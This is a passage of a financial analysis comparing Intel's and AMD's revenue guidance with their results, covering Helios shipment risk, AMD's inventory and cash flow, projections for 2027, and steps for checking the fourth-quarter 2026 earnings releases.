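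The table compares the midpoint of each company's guidance with its actual revenue, in billions of dollars. AMD's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*. All other figures come from the companies' earnings releases, including Intel (2026) for the first quarter. AMD's record covers three quarters because the table has no AMD forecast for the first quarter of 2026.

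| Quarter | Intel midpoint | Intel actual | Intel surprise | AMD midpoint | AMD actual | AMD surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 13.3 | 13.67 | +2.8% | 9.6 | 10.3 | +7% |
| First quarter 2026 | 12.2 | 13.58 | +11.3% | – | 10.3 | – |
| Second quarter 2026 | 14.3 | 16.13 | +12.8% | 11.2 | 11.54 | +3.0% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.3 | 16.51 | +1.3% | 13.0 | 13.38 | +2.9% |

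Intel's actual first-quarter revenue was $13.6 billion, which replaces the guidance used earlier in this report. That was $3.3 billion more than AMD's revenue, so the gap was narrowest in the third quarter, not the first. The new figure also raises Intel's expected 2026 revenue from around $60 billion to $61.7 billion.

AMD finished above the top of its range in all three quarters, although by less than $0.1 billion in the second. Intel finished above the top of its range twice and inside it twice. Neither company finished below the midpoint of its range.

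These records are short and come from a year of very strong chip demand, when cautious forecasts were easy to beat. They don't show how wrong either company's guidance can be when demand suddenly weakens, as it now has for PCs.

AMD's forecast also requires faster growth than the ones it has beaten. The midpoints of its earlier forecasts were 4%, 9% and 13% above the previous quarter's revenue, while $17 billion is 27% above. AMD has to add $3.6 billion in quarterly revenue to reach it, about twice the $1.8 billion it added in the third quarter.

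### The error needed to reverse the order

Intel would match AMD's revenue if it beat its $15.5 billion midpoint by 9.7% while AMD met its $17 billion forecast, or if AMD missed by 8.8% while Intel hit its midpoint. Smaller errors would also be enough if they occurred together. If Intel beat its midpoint by 4.6% and AMD missed by the same percentage, the two companies would tie at about $16.2 billion.

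Intel had two surprises larger than 9.7%, both in the first half of 2026. AMD had no shortfalls in the quarters covered, so none of them combined an Intel beat with an AMD miss.

The next table applies each quarter's surprises to the current midpoints.

| If both companies repeated their surprises from | Intel | AMD | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $15.9 billion | $18.2 billion | $2.3 billion |
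| Second quarter 2026 | $17.48 billion | $17.51 billion | $0.03 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | $15.7 billion | $17.5 billion | $1.8 billion |

If both companies beat their forecasts by as much as they did in the first quarter, Intel's best, their sales would be practically level. Intel would sell $17.25 billion, and AMD could stay ahead by exceeding the $17 billion midpoint of its guidance by 1.5%. AMD's smallest surprise in the table is nearly twice that.

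### Why Intel's large surprises would be hard to repeat

In both quarters, Intel could sell nearly everything it made, so better factory output directly increased revenue. Tan and Zinsner attributed the first-quarter result to strong demand, better supply than expected, higher prices and a more expensive mix of products. Intel also earned one-time revenue from some chips whose value it had already written down because it doubted they would sell.

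The starting point was unusually low as well. In January, Intel had expected its supply to be at its lowest in the first quarter.

Intel's second-quarter revenue beat the midpoint of its guidance by $1.8 billion because yields improved and wafers moved through the factories faster. Tan and Zinsner reported in July that output on Intel's 18A process was about 25% above target. PC and server revenue both exceeded Intel's expectations.

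In the fourth quarter, extra output can help only in servers, because PC makers are cutting orders. If the whole $1.5 billion had to come from DCAI, the segment's revenue would have to reach $9.4 billion to $9.9 billion, 28% to 35% more than in the third quarter. The segment's fastest quarterly growth this year was 24%.

The third quarter is the best guide to the fourth because the PC slowdown had already begun. Intel's data center and AI business (DCAI) did much better than analysts expected and its PC business did much worse, so total revenue was only 1.3% above the midpoint of Intel's guidance.

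Server sales could still come in somewhat better than expected. In July, Zinsner expected Intel's supply to grow mostly toward the end of the third quarter and in the fourth, especially for servers. He said this before the explosion in Israel, but Intel makes most of its newer Xeons at other factories. It seems reasonable to expect Intel to beat its outlook by a few percent, in line with the smaller surprises in its record.

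### What could move the totals before December 26

The timing of Helios deliveries is the largest risk to AMD's total. Jean Hu's forecast of $12.8 billion for Data Center averages nearly $1 billion a week. A delay of about 11 days in all Data Center shipments would move $1.5 billion into the next quarter and erase AMD's lead over Intel at the midpoints of their forecasts. Because AMD is still increasing production, revenue in the last weeks of December will probably be above the weekly average, so a shorter delay could have the same effect.

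A delay is unlikely to affect every shipment, because EPYC processors and older accelerators don't depend on Helios. If only Helios slipped, AMD would have to lose about a third of the $4.3 billion increase it expects in Data Center revenue. Many of the racks go to a few very large customers, so a problem at one or two sites could matter if those customers refused delivery until their buildings were ready.

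Helios is on schedule so far. In August, Su expected it to start bringing in revenue at the end of the third quarter and considerably more in the fourth (郑, 2026, *AMD收入展望不及最高预期，盘后跌超9%*). AMD began volume shipments of the accelerators in the third quarter. Su also forecast that server revenue would grow by more than 80% in the second half, and it more than doubled in the third quarter.

The factory restart in Israel can't by itself change which company ranks higher, since even a perfect recovery would add only about $300 million. The Intel 3 process and substrate supply matter more because they limit a much larger share of Xeon sales.

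PC orders could move Intel's total further, but they would move AMD's in the same direction. If sales fell by 10% instead of 20%, Intel would gain about $0.8 billion from its PC segment and AMD about $0.4 billion from PCs and gaming, narrowing the gap by only $0.4 billion. Sales in those businesses would have to rise by about 14% from the third quarter to close the whole gap, which is implausible in the current market. A deeper fall than the companies expect would widen the gap, because Intel would lose more sales than AMD.

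AMD's two acquisitions planned for the end of the year are unlikely to affect the result much, because any revenue they brought in would count only from the day each deal closed. 东方财富网 identified them as Taalas, which makes specialized chips for running AI models, and World Labs, an AI research company.

### Two readings of AMD's inventory and cash flow

AMD held $11.5 billion of inventory at the end of the third quarter. Its free cash flow, the cash from operations left after spending on buildings and equipment, fell by almost two-thirds from a year earlier, according to Dina. The year-earlier figure was a record, but a fall that large while revenue grew 45% still needs an explanation.

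AMD may have bought parts for racks it was about to deliver, which would be reassuring. A supplier has to pay for wafers, memory and packaging months before a customer pays for the finished system, so a company growing this quickly can report record profits while its cash flow falls.

Inventory may instead be high because AMD can't finish its products or customers aren't ready for them. A rack missing one component stays in inventory even if AMD has plenty of accelerators. High inventory would then be an early sign of delays that could bring revenue below $17 billion.

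One way to compare these readings is to measure inventory in days of sales, based on what the products cost to make. StockStory's *AMD’s (NASDAQ:AMD) Q2 Sales Top Estimates But Stock Drops* (2026) reports 152 days for the second quarter, down from 160 in the first. AMD's third-quarter cost of sales was about $6.2 billion, so its $11.5 billion of inventory would last about 170 days at that rate, which means inventory grew faster than sales.

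AMD's inventory is nearly normal when measured against expected rather than past costs. At $17 billion of revenue and a 55% gross margin, AMD's cost of sales in the fourth quarter would be about $7.7 billion, and the same inventory would last 137 days. A similar calculation for the end of the second quarter, using third-quarter costs, gives roughly 130 days.

This argument is partly circular, because the inventory looks normal only if AMD makes the sales it bought the parts for. Still, it does show that the forecast growth is enough to explain the inventory.

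The cash flow figures fit the same account. StockStory's 13.5% free cash flow margin for the second quarter implies free cash flow of about $1.6 billion, so the weakness appeared in the third quarter. The 152-day figure implies inventory of roughly $9 billion at the end of June, so AMD added more than $2 billion of inventory over the next three months, which exceeds its free cash flow for the second quarter. AMD's investments in its customers don't explain the weakness, because free cash flow as usually defined excludes purchases of other companies' shares.

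The first reading is more convincing, because several customers already have working racks and AMD met its August schedule. But AMD's inventory is better evidence that it has secured parts than that it can deliver systems by a certain date. At Intel, for comparison, finished products made up only 22% of inventory at the end of June. Some of AMD's inventory is also probably for 2027.

### Whether AMD would stay ahead in 2027

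AMD expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027. If it reaches the midpoint of its fourth-quarter guidance, 2026 revenue will be $52.2 billion, and 80% growth would bring 2027 revenue to about $94 billion. Intel would need to grow 52% to reach the same revenue.

Su expects server processor revenue to double in 2027 and data center AI revenue to grow faster. In August, she had forecast that server processor revenue would grow more than 70% and data center segment revenue would at least double, Zheng reported. She said in November that customers had expanded their plans and AMD had obtained more supply.

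AMD's forecasts are consistent with one another. Its Data Center revenue for 2026 should come to about $34 billion, which leaves $18 billion for its other businesses. If revenue from those businesses stayed flat in 2027, Data Center would have to bring in $76 billion for AMD to reach $94 billion. That would be 81% of the total, and AMD forecasts more than 80%.

The forecast also doesn't require growth to keep accelerating. Revenue would have to rise about 13% a quarter from $17 billion, which is slower than the 16% in the third quarter of 2026 and the 27% expected in the fourth. It would still have to reach about $28 billion by the last quarter of 2027. That depends on a few customers having enough money, electricity and finished buildings, none of which AMD controls.

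AMD could miss its forecast by a wide margin and still outsell Intel. The table shows what Intel would need to match AMD over the full year, assuming that Intel's PC revenue falls by 10%, in line with its forecast for the PC market, and that revenue from its smaller businesses doesn't change.

| AMD's growth in 2027 | AMD's revenue | Growth Intel would need | Growth DCAI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
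| 30% (flat at $17 billion a quarter) | $68 billion | 10% | 35% |
| 40% | $73 billion | 18% | 54% |
| 80% | $94 billion | 52% | 132% |

Intel could plausibly catch up if AMD's revenue stopped growing after the fourth quarter. DCAI's revenue is on course to rise by nearly 60% in 2026, so 35% growth the next year is achievable. If AMD achieved even half of its forecast growth, Intel would need another year in servers almost as strong as this one and no deeper fall in PCs.

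Intel is trying to expand supply quickly. In April, it raised its plan for 2026 capital spending from flat or lower than in 2025 to flat, and in July it raised the plan again to more than $20 billion. It also announced in July a €5 billion investment in capacity for Xeons made on Intel 3, the process whose yields are holding Intel back. Rooprai and Cherney (2026), in *Intel signals slower growth as PC market remains under pressure*, quoted Zinsner promising "disciplined investments in capacity and working capital".

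There should be demand for the extra chips. Zinsner forecast strong double-digit growth in the number of server processors sold across the industry in both 2026 and 2027, with momentum lasting into 2028. Several customers have signed long-term agreements with Intel.

Intel's new capacity will arrive gradually, while the PC slowdown and the explosion will still be reducing its revenue early in 2027. Tan expects memory prices to be a very serious problem that year, 凤凰网 reported. Any lead AMD takes in December is therefore likely to last through the first half of 2027, unless customers pause their Helios orders. The second half is harder to predict because Intel should have more supply by then and AMD will need much larger deliveries to keep growing.

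### How to check the results in early 2027

Intel will probably report before AMD, as it did in each of the past two quarters. The comparison should be made only after both companies have reported.

1. In each release, find the statement of operations and the column for the three months ended December 26, 2026. Fourth-quarter releases also include a column for the full year, which is easy to read by mistake.
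2. Read the line for net revenue in millions of dollars. Headlines round the figures, and Intel's revenue of $13,653 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $13,674 million in the fourth both became "$13.7 billion". Don't add up Intel's segments instead, because their revenues include internal sales.
3. Subtract Intel's revenue from AMD's. If the answer is positive, AMD sold more.
4. Compare each total with the company's own midpoint, $15.5 billion for Intel and $17 billion for AMD. A news report that a company "beat expectations" usually refers to analysts' consensus, which changed after both companies published their forecasts.
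5. Read the segments to find the cause of any surprise. At Intel, compare CCPG with about $6.5 billion and DCAI with $7.9 billion to $8.4 billion. At AMD, compare Data Center with about $12.8 billion. Check the notes for changes in what each segment includes.
6. Compare profits last, using GAAP figures for both companies or non-GAAP figures for both.

Both releases will probably include guidance for the first quarter of 2027. That guidance belongs in a separate comparison, because comparing one company's first-quarter guidance with the other's fourth-quarter result would mix two quarters.
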